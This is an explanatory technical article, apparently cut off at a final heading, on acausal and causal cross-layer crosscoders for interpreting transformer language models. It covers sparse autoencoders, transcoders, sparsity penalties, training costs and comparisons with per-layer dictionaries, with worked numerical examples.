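# Acausal and causal cross-layer crosscoders and their use in circuit analysis

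## Why a separate dictionary for every layer repeats the same features

A cross-layer crosscoder is a tool for finding out what a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, represents while it processes text. It is a type of sparse dictionary, which is a large set of learned units called latents. Only a few latents are active on any given piece of text, and ideally each captures one thing the model represents. Most sparse dictionaries cover a single layer of the model, but each crosscoder latent covers many. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method.

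An acausal crosscoder reads every layer at once, while each latent in a causal crosscoder depends only on what the model has computed by a certain layer. The difference matters most for circuit analysis, the attempt to work out which internal steps lead to a model's output.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts out as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the information at its own position. Both steps work by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is simply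 a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of every attention and MLP step so far.

If a stream has only three numbers, the embedding might be (1, 0, 0), with layer 1 adding (0, 2, 0) and layer 2 adding (0, 0, 1). Layer 3 then receives (1, 2, 1), which still contains the 2 from layer 1. Layer 30 will receive it too, unless a layer in between adds −2 in the same place. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons clear information this way, because their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

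### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, a readout along B's direction gives −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the error. When A and B are both active with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are equally active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons that respond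 to several unrelated things can arise without it.

If features are sparse in this sense, it should be possible to recover them by looking for a short sum. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, illustrate the idea with a decomposition of the word vector for "apple": 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile&IT", and a remainder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from data. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into latent activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

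$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents, typically $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, so the SAE learns to use few latents for each token. Each latent's column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in this way. The model had no second layer in which a feature could turn up again. For deeper models, researchers have usually trained one SAE per layer independently.

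### Transcoders, circuits and attribution

An SAE describes which features are present at one point, but not how an MLP turned some features into others. A path from a feature before the MLP to one after it can run through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders, which have the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE but take the MLP's input and predict its output. In the first MLP of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, they found a latent whose encoder responds most to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It seems to fire on European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

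A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which combines two attention heads in different layers. Given the text A B C … A B, the earlier head records at each position which token came before it. The later head uses this record to find the token that followed B last time, which is C, and raises its probability.

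To decide which edges belong in a circuit, one needs attributions: how much of a later node's activation to credit to an earlier one. Between two transcoder latents at the same token, along the direct path through the residual stream, Dunefsky and colleagues get this by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{attribution} = z_{\text{earlier}} \times \left(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}}\right)$$

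An earlier latent's contribution to a later one is its activation on the given input multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector $d$ with the later latent's encoder vector $e$. The dot product is the same for every input. If the surname latent has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later latent. If the later latent's activation is 5, the surname latent accounts for two fifths of it.

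### Features that persist

Suppose layer 3 writes a feature into the residual stream and no later layer removes it. The SAEs for layers 4, 5, 6 and so on then all have to reconstruct activations that contain this feature. Because these SAEs share no weights, each one needs its own latent for it.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) looked for such copies in GPT-2 small, using existing SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. It correlated the activations of latents in adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. A latent for panic and anxiety in layer 0 had a near copy in layer 1, which had one in layer 2, and so on through layer 5, with a correlation between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step.

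Balcells and colleagues found that duplication was common but far from total. With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and up to 80% did in the later layers. The next layer's SAE could have missed a feature that was still there, so they looked for the vanished features in its reconstruction error. They found no evidence of them, so the features had probably gone, or had split or merged with others.

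Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found more continuity across layers in experiments mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B, reported in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For latents from the residual stream after a layer, they searched for the most similar decoder vector in the stream before that layer, the MLP output and the attention output. A match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature along. A match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it, and matches in both the earlier stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer processed an existing feature. The share of features with a predecessor only in the earlier stream started to rise around layer 16 of 26, and after layer 18 most features came from preceding layers.

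The two results conflict less than they appear to. They come from different models, and the amount of repetition found between per-layer dictionaries also depends on how similar two features must be to count as copies. A correlation cutoff of 0.95 rejects a feature that has become somewhat narrower from one layer to the next, while a search for the nearest direction can still match it.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give evidence that does not rely on matching latents. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, then trained the later SAE only on what the map left unexplained. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs recovered less of the raw variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%). But when both kinds read clean activations and their reconstructions replaced four layers at once, the new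 SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. In the harder setting, where each SAE reads activations already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents and worse with 160 or 320. Ordinary per-layer SAEs therefore seem to use capacity on information that a linear map could have carried forward.

For circuit analysis the wasted latents are less of a problem than the clutter they cause. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say with a logical "and", into feature 3. All three are still there at layer L+4. The SAEs then find the following:

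| Layer | Features in that layer's SAE | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

That makes 13 nodes for three features. Features 1 and 2 each need four arrows to connect their copies across layers, and feature 3 needs two, so ten arrows represent only a feature causing itself. Another four run from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, two for each layer that combines them. An ideal crosscoder would have three nodes, with one arrow from each of features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

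Real models contain patterns that resemble the "and" in this example. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a layer-2 latent for mentions of Estonia that was almost never active unless two layer-1 latents were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A latent for lamb showed the same pattern with one latent for sheep and similar animals and another for the word "Lamb". These are correlations, which were only weakly related to causal effect in ablation tests. They still suggest that a circuit diagram should show how features combine into new ones, which is easy to miss among arrows that connect copies of the same feature, such as "panic" to "panic".

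The more layers a feature persists through, the more a crosscoder can shorten the attribution path. Suppose a latent computed at layer 10 gets most of its activation from a feature that has been in the residual stream since layer 1. With per-layer SAEs, the attribution has to pass through a copy of the feature at every layer in between. If one crosscoder latent covers all those layers, the attribution goes directly back to layer 1. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this shorter path probably differs from the causal steps in the model.

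### Features that several layers compute together

Persistence makes per-layer dictionaries redundant. They could also miss features altogether, if a model spreads the computation of one feature over several layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and it follows from the additive form of the stream. Leave attention aside and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two consecutive MLPs. With input $x$, the stream after both is

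$$x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big)$$

If $F_2$ does not depend on $F_1$'s output, the last term is $F_2(x)$ and the result is $x + F_1(x) + F_2(x)$, which is what a single MLP with the neurons of both would produce. The two layers are parallel branches except for one connection through which the first can influence the second. This arrangement would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps.

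In an extreme case, the neurons of one wide MLP could be scattered at random over ten layers, with one part of the residual stream reserved for their inputs and another for their outputs. If the MLP computes many features in superposition, each feature is a weighted sum over many neurons. No layer writes where another reads, so scattering the neurons does not change the final sum. But an SAE halfway up would be fitting partial sums, in which the errors have not yet cancelled as they should. A transcoder for any one layer would do even worse, because it predicts the output of a single MLP and none of the ten MLPs produces a whole feature.

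It is unclear how often trained models do this. Lindsey and colleagues observed features that build up gradually over several layers, but they point out that a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies would look the same.

### What makes it the same feature

A dictionary that spans layers needs a rule for deciding whether two layers, such as 4 and 9, hold the same feature. Yun and colleagues seem to have made the earliest attempt, and their rule was that the same feature has the same direction in every layer. They pooled activations from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, and fitted a single set of directions to them. They measured each direction's strength in a layer by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients there, then plotted that strength across layers. The curves were fairly smooth, and they took this to mean that strong early features fade slowly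 instead of vanishing.

One of their directions responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples include every sense of the word, such as the left hand, the left wing of a party, and a man who left his family. By layer 4, only the verb for departing remains. A simple classifier using only this coefficient at layer 4 recognises the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Under the shared-direction rule, this is one feature at every layer, but it could equally be counted as two because it responds to different uses of the word at layers 0 and 4.

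Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied the same rule to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained a single SAE on all layers, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate training example, so a latent has one direction but can be active at some layers and inactive at others. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one. The variance in the layers at which a latent was active was roughly 1 to 10% as large for a single token as over all tokens.

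This may mean that features last for fewer layers than the persistence argument assumes, or that they persist but change direction between layers, so that a latent with a fixed direction stops detecting them. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changes in direction with learned transformations that bring every layer closer to the final layer's coordinates, and the results changed little. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, but the transformations came from a method for predicting the model's output and did not have to align individual features.

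Crosscoders instead treat a feature as the same at two layers if it is active on the same inputs. Each latent has one activation per token, shared across all layers, but a separate decoder vector for each layer, so its direction can change between layers. This rule can also fail, because two distinct features that always occur together will look like one.

Lawson and colleagues had started with a similar design, which joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it. Each latent had only one activation per token, so they could not plot how its activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that one code should describe both an early layer, which mostly represents the token itself, and a late layer, which represents much more of its context. Computing the code also requires running the model through all its layers first.

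## How an acausal crosscoder reads and reconstructs every layer

An acausal crosscoder is essentially an SAE on the concatenated activations of all layers, a design that Lawson and colleagues abandoned. It differs from an ordinary SAE in how it balances the layers against each other and how it penalises latents that span several layers.

### From activations to latents and back

The crosscoder processes one token position at a time. It takes the activation vector $h_\ell$ at that position from every layer $\ell$ in a chosen set $S$, usually from the residual stream.

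The first step is to normalise these vectors, because their lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Training minimises squared error, so a 10% error adds 1 to the loss for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 100. Without normalisation, the crosscoder would mostly learn to reconstruct the layers with the longest vectors. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer separately, so that all layers contribute comparably to the loss. McDougall and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a fixed number that makes their mean squared length 1. After training, they fold these numbers into the crosscoder's weights so that users can feed in raw activations.

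Each layer has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder multiplies each activation vector by the encoder for its layer, adds up the results, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. To reconstruct the activations, it multiplies the resulting latent activations by a separate decoder matrix for each layer:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell \in S} W^{\ell}_{enc}\, h_\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{dec}\, z + b^{\ell}_{dec}$$

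$z$ is the list of latent activations, with one number per latent for the whole stack of layers. $W^{\ell}_{enc}$ and $W^{\ell}_{dec}$ are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer $\ell$, $b_{enc}$ is a bias that all layers share, $b^{\ell}_{dec}$ is the decoder bias for layer $\ell$, and $\hat h_\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's activations. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder of this kind on eight layers of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. With 16,384 latents, it has a 16,384 by 768 encoder matrix and a 768 by 16,384 decoder matrix for each layer.

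An acausal crosscoder sums the contributions from all layers before applying the ReLU, so weak signals from several layers can activate a latent together. If four layers each contribute 0.3 and the bias is −1, the latent's activation is 0.2, although none of those layers could have activated it alone. This is useful if the model spreads the computation of a feature over several layers.

An SAE is the special case of an acausal crosscoder with only one layer. Causal crosscoders use the same formulas but fix some of the matrices at zero. The activations can also come from places other than the residual stream between layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an acausal crosscoder that covers 17 points, including those before and after each attention and MLP step, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories.

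### A worked example

Take two layers, two dimensions per layer and a single latent, with all biases at zero. The feature points along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0.6, 0.8) at layer 2, so its direction turns by about 53 degrees. On one token it has strength 2 at both layers, which makes the activations (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). If the latent's encoder vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), its activation is

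$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 1.6\big) = \text{ReLU}(1 + 1) = 2$$

The decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct the activations exactly, as (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary that gives each latent the same direction at every layer, as Yun and colleagues did, could not do this with one latent. Its best direction would be halfway between the two, which would reconstruct both activations as (1.6, 0.8), with a squared error equal to a fifth of each activation's squared length.

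The crosscoder does worse when the feature is present at only one of the layers. Suppose the activations on another token are (2, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 0) at layer 2. The latent's activation falls to 1, and the reconstructions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first is half as long as it should be, and the second contains a feature that is absent from layer 2. The crosscoder would need more latents to correct this. The change at layer 2 has also altered the reconstruction of layer 1, even though the model computes layer 1 first.

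The activations in this example determine the decoder vectors, but the encoder vectors are less constrained. On the first token, the latent would also have an activation of 2 with encoder vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 0), which read only layer 1, or (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which read only layer 2. If the feature always has the same strength at both layers, both alternatives reconstruct the activations as well as the original encoder vectors do. Demou and colleagues make the related criticism that the standard crosscoder's reconstruction error is a sum of separate errors for each layer and does not control how much a latent's activation depends on each layer.

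### The sparsity penalty

The training loss adds a penalty on active latents to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in S} \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \Big(\sum_{\ell \in S} \|d_i^{\ell}\|\Big)$$

The vector $d_i^{\ell}$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$ (column $i$ of $W^{\ell}_{dec}$), and $\|d_i^{\ell}\|$ is its norm. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The penalty includes the decoder norms because, without them, the crosscoder could halve every latent activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

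Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways to combine the norms from different layers. One is to add them up, as in the formula above. The other is to join a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and take its norm, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|^2}$, which might seem more natural. For two layers and a latent activation of 1, the penalties (before multiplying by $\lambda$) compare as follows:

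| Decoder norms at layers 1 and 2 | Sum of norms | Norm of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| One latent with (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| One latent with (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| Two latents, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Spreading a fixed total decoder norm over more layers leaves the penalty unchanged under the sum, but lowers it under the norm of the joined vector. The joined vector also barely penalizes a small decoder vector at an extra layer. If a latent has a decoder norm of 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at another raises the penalty by only about 0.005, compared with 0.1 under the sum. Latents therefore tend to keep nonzero decoder vectors at every layer. The sum instead pushes small norms to zero, which leaves some latents specific to one layer.

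Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments because they wanted to find layer-specific features as well as shared ones, and to compare the crosscoder's loss with that of per-layer SAEs. Suppose a feature is present with norm 1 at all 18 layers of a model. If 18 SAEs each have their own copy of the feature, their total penalty is 18 per unit of activation. The penalty for one crosscoder latent is also 18 under the sum, but only 4.2 under the joined norm. The joined norm would therefore give the crosscoder a lower loss than the SAEs even if its reconstruction were no better. Where neither reason for using the sum applies, they suggest that the joined norm may be preferable, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

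### What the sum of norms can hide

A crosscoder can also span two models instead of two layers, and most tests of the penalty use that setup. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the sum of the two models' decoder norms encourages latents with a substantial decoder norm for only one model, while penalizing a single norm over both models does not.

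The last row of the table shows a weakness of the sum. Two latents that each cover one layer incur the same penalty as one latent that covers both, so the penalty does not encourage the crosscoder to merge copies of a persistent feature. It merges them only because the number of latents is limited. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a latent shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, training favours the shared ones. A latent exclusive to one model then has to be active more often to reduce the error enough to be kept, and it tends to respond to several unrelated things. In their experiments on small Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In a synthetic test that supports this explanation, the gap appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 true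 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450. Latents for features specific to one layer may have the same problem, since they compete with latents that can reduce the error at many layers.

The penalty can also remove a decoder vector that would have been useful. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.4$, the crosscoder minimises $(2 - r)^2 + 0.4r$ at each layer, where $r$ is the length of the reconstruction, and the best value is 1.8 instead of 2. If the feature had a length of only 0.15 at layer 2, the same calculation would give −0.05. Since a length cannot be negative, the decoder vector there would shrink to zero, and the feature would seem absent from layer 2 although it is present there.

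Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder with the summed penalty on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of its chat version. The decoder norms suggested that 3,176 latents existed only in the chat model. To check, they found the multiple of each latent's contribution to the chat model that best explained the base model's reconstruction error. A latent absent from the base model should give a multiple near zero, but some gave a multiple about half as large as the one for the chat model. When they fitted the base model's reconstruction instead of its error, many of the supposedly chat-only latents gave multiples that overlapped with those of shared latents, which suggests that other latents were already reconstructing the same information. Most of the 3,176 turned out not to be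 specific to the chat model. The formula is the same when the activations come from two layers, so a decoder norm of zero at some layer is weak evidence that a feature is missing there.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Minder and colleagues largely removed these problems by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that directly limits the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each latent activation by the latent's summed decoder norms, ranks the results, and keeps only the activations with the $n \times k$ largest values. Each token therefore has $k$ active latents on average, but complicated tokens can have more than simple ones. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

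BatchTopK does not push decoder norms towards zero. It also encourages merging copies of a latent into one, because each active latent counts only once towards the limit, however many layers it reconstructs. In the comparison by Minder and colleagues, where both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per token, most of the latents that appeared chat-only under BatchTopK were in fact chat-only.

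Recent cross-layer work uses the rule. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets $k = 20$ with 1,536 latents, and Demou and colleagues set $k = 64$ with no penalty on decoder norms.

The main alternative is JumpReLU, which gives each latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary ReLU needs a negative bias to remove weak signals, but the bias also weakens strong ones. With a bias of −1, inputs of 1.2 and 3 become 0.2 and 2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves them at 1.2 and 3. However, a small change in the threshold usually changes no activation, so ordinary gradients cannot train the threshold. Researchers instead use an artificial gradient for inputs close to it.

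Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a different penalty, in which each latent contributes $\tanh(4 z_i \|d_i\|)$. The contribution levels off at 1, reaching 0.38 when $z_i\|d_i\|$ is 0.1 and 0.999 when it is 1. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active latents, and it shrinks strong activations much less than the original loss does. The recipe is for both SAEs and crosscoders, and it uses a single norm per latent. If applied literally to decoder vectors joined across layers, it would bring back the joined norm that Lindsey and colleagues had avoided.

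McDougall and colleagues directly penalise the number of active latents per token. They set a target, such as 50 or 150, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance above or below it.

According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, BatchTopK became popular for SAEs partly because it is much easier to train than the original JumpReLU method. The post recommends Anthropic's version to people who had given up on JumpReLU and notes that the open-source library SAELens now supports it.

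All these methods limit how many latents are active, but many active latents can still feed into the same MLP neuron, which makes the next computation hard to follow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* adds a penalty on every latent's input to a neuron except the largest. In a standard crosscoder, the largest input accounts for about 30% of the total on average. The penalty can raise this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. At a moderate setting, keeping only the largest input to each neuron in one middle layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for the standard crosscoder. With a stronger penalty, the full reconstruction was only about half as good at preserving the model's predictions in that layer, a decline that the reconstruction error did not reflect.

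### Starting values and dead latents

Training a cross-layer crosscoder is quite sensitive to the initial length of its decoder vectors. One likely reason is that the contributions of all layers add up. SAE training often starts with each encoder vector equal to the matching decoder vector. In the worked example, this would make the encoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The latent's activation would be 4 instead of 2, and both reconstructions would be twice the correct length. The squared error would be 8, the same as for reconstructing nothing. With 18 layers instead of two, the overshoot would be far larger. One open-source crosscoder, which compares two models, starts with decoder vectors of length 0.08, but its developers did not tune this value systematically.

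Anthropic initializes the decoder weights randomly. When the dictionary reconstructs the same activations it reads, as an acausal crosscoder does, Anthropic initializes the encoder as a copy of the decoder multiplied by $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $m$ is the number of latents. A crosscoder usually has many more latents than input dimensions, so the encoder weights start much smaller than the decoder weights.

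Another common problem is dead latents, which are never active. They get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they tend to stay dead. Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start, then raises the sparsity penalty steadily from zero throughout training. It also adds a very small penalty on inactive latents, which pushes them towards their thresholds. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a latent counts as dead after 1,000 training steps with almost no activation. An extra loss term then trains the dead latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves.

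McDougall and colleagues initialize their crosscoders from trained single-layer SAEs instead of random weights. These crosscoders are weakly causal, so each latent reads only one layer. When they simply pooled latents from the SAEs, they got many near-copies of the same feature from different layers, a problem that would also affect an acausal crosscoder. To avoid this, they go through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest, and each time they select a latent, they rule out the later latents whose encoder vectors best match its decoder vector. The resulting crosscoder starts with more active latents than they want, so they lower the target number gradually over 50,000 training steps.

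## How many latents a crosscoder saves and what it costs to train

If many features persist from layer to layer, one crosscoder should need fewer latents than a set of per-layer SAEs to describe the same activations. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model by training one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers and comparing it with 18 per-layer SAEs.

Both methods used the same sparsity coefficient. With a fixed amount of training compute, one can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer, and the best balance may differ between the two methods. Lindsey and colleagues therefore varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and chose the best dictionary size for each amount of compute. They mainly compared evaluation loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, summed over all layers.

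### What each latent costs

The cost of a training step depends mainly on the size of the encoder and decoder matrices. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions. For each token, an SAE latent needs 1,000 multiplications in the encoder and another 1,000 in the decoder. A latent in an 18-layer crosscoder has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer, so it needs 36,000. Computing the gradients raises both costs in about the same proportion, and running the model to collect the activations costs the same either way. For dictionaries of different sizes, this gives:

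| Dictionary | Total latents | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder with 18,000 latents | 18,000 | 648 million |
| 18 SAEs with 18,000 latents each | 324,000 | 648 million |
| 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each | 18,000 | 36 million |

In general, a crosscoder with $F$ latents over $L$ layers takes as much compute to train as $L$ SAEs with $F$ latents each, which have $L \times F$ latents in total. If the SAEs have only $F$ latents in total, they take $1/L$ as much compute. The 18-layer crosscoder therefore uses 18 times as much compute per training step, and has 18 times as many weights, as SAEs with the same total number of latents. SAEs that use the same compute per step as the crosscoder have 18 times as many latents.

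Doubling both the model's layers and the crosscoder's latents quadruples the weights and the multiplications. For their causal multi-layer dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues brought the multiplications back to roughly linear growth with software that skips inactive latents. They still had to split the decoder weights across many devices, and they trained crosscoders on only four layers of each model. An acausal crosscoder would gain less from such software because its encoder also covers every layer and has to run in full before the active latents are known.

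Demou and colleagues needed about 42 hours on one H100 GPU to train a modified crosscoder of modest size, with 16,384 latents on eight layers of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder would have been less than 10% faster to train.

### Fewer latents, more compute

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower evaluation loss than the SAEs. If every feature belonged to a single layer, each latent would need only one of its 18 decoder vectors, and the crosscoder's extra weights would have been of little use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the layers contain considerable redundant, linearly correlated structure, which the crosscoder treats as cross-layer features.

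Suppose 500 features are present at all 18 layers. If each layer has its own SAE with 1,000 latents, every SAE uses half of its latents on these features, which leaves 9,000 across all the SAEs for everything else. A crosscoder with the same total of 18,000 latents needs only 500 for these features, which leaves 17,500.

At equal training compute, the SAEs did better. For large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same evaluation loss. This is not surprising, because 18 SAEs with 18,000 latents each have room for every decoder vector of an 18,000-latent crosscoder and lack only its ability to read several layers at once.

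The size of the gap is more informative because it roughly indicates how many layers each feature spans. If no feature appeared at more than one layer, the crosscoder would need 18 times as many latents as each SAE to cover the same features, and so 18 times as much compute. If every feature appeared at all 18 layers, the two methods would need the same compute. By this crude calculation, a factor of two corresponds to features that each span nine layers. The true relationship is less exact because the loss also depends on the length of training, and a crosscoder can merge distinct features that usually occur together.

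Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting. The comparison covers one model and one sparsity coefficient, so the factor of two may not hold elsewhere. Later results are mixed. Demou and colleagues found that standard crosscoders reconstructed activations worse than per-layer SAEs on four models, but Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, found that crosscoders disturbed the outputs of eight models less. Neither study compared the methods over a range of compute budgets, so they do not settle whether the factor of two is right.

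### Two ways to count active latents

Counting latents is a reasonable alternative to evaluation loss for comparing a crosscoder with per-layer SAEs. The penalty in the loss sums decoder norms across layers, so the loss roughly counts pairs of a latent and a layer. A feature present in ten layers makes ten pairs with either method, so the loss doesn't reflect the saving from merging that feature into one latent. Counting each latent only once gives ten latents for the SAEs and one for the crosscoder.

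The difference adds up over all the features on a token. If 20 features span ten layers each and another 30 occupy a single layer each, the counts are:

| | (Latent, layer) pairs | Active latents in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | 230 | 230 |
| Ideal crosscoder | 230 | 50 |

The number of pairs is the right measure for describing one layer at a time. In an 18-layer model, 230 pairs are about 13 latents per layer with either method, and a researcher studying only layer 9 has the same number to interpret. The number of active latents matters more for describing the whole model. To draw a circuit diagram for this token, a researcher must interpret 230 latents from the SAEs but only 50 from the crosscoder.

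Lindsey and colleagues made this second comparison by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of latents active on a token. They summed L0 across all 18 SAEs and used the dictionaries with the best training loss at each of several compute budgets. By this measure, the crosscoder described the whole model's activations much more concisely than the SAEs did, even though it was less efficient in terms of training compute and evaluation loss.

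This count somewhat favours crosscoders because a crosscoder latent can have 18 different directions, yet it counts the same as an SAE latent with one. The shorter list is easier to interpret only if each latent has the same meaning at all the layers it covers.

A small dictionary can still have many active latents. The single SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers takes about as much compute to train as a separate SAE of the same size for each layer, and its reconstruction error is comparable to theirs. But on a given token, its latents are often active at only one layer. Different latents are active at other layers, so the total number active across the model probably remains high.

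### Restricting latents to neighbouring layers

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a design between per-layer SAEs and a full crosscoder, to reduce training compute. In their windowed or "convolutional" crosscoder, each latent reads and reconstructs only a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. A window of one layer gives ordinary SAEs, and a window of 18 gives the full crosscoder. With a window of six, each latent takes a third as much compute as in the full crosscoder.

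Lindsey and colleagues found that the evaluation loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all of them. If most features spanned at most six layers, widening the window much beyond six would have helped little. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder with the same training compute. In the example above, 18,000 latents with six-layer windows would do about as well as 6,000 latents that cover all 18 layers. These results fit their observation that features vary in how many layers they span, and that many fade gradually instead of stopping at a particular layer.

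Sharing latents between neighbouring layers can still help in other designs. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one ordinary SAE for each group of similar layers. These grouped SAEs consistently did better than a set of smaller SAEs, one per layer, sized to require the same total compute. For example, 12 layers in four groups could have four SAEs with 12,000 latents each, compared with 12 SAEs with 4,000 each, for a total of 48,000 latents in both cases.

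The grouped SAEs need less compute than a crosscoder because they process one layer's activation vector at a time and have only one encoder and one decoder vector per latent, but they cannot follow a feature whose direction changes within a group. The result therefore supports the idea that neighbouring layers share features, but it does not show that a windowed crosscoder would be a good use of compute.

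### Clustering SAE latents after training

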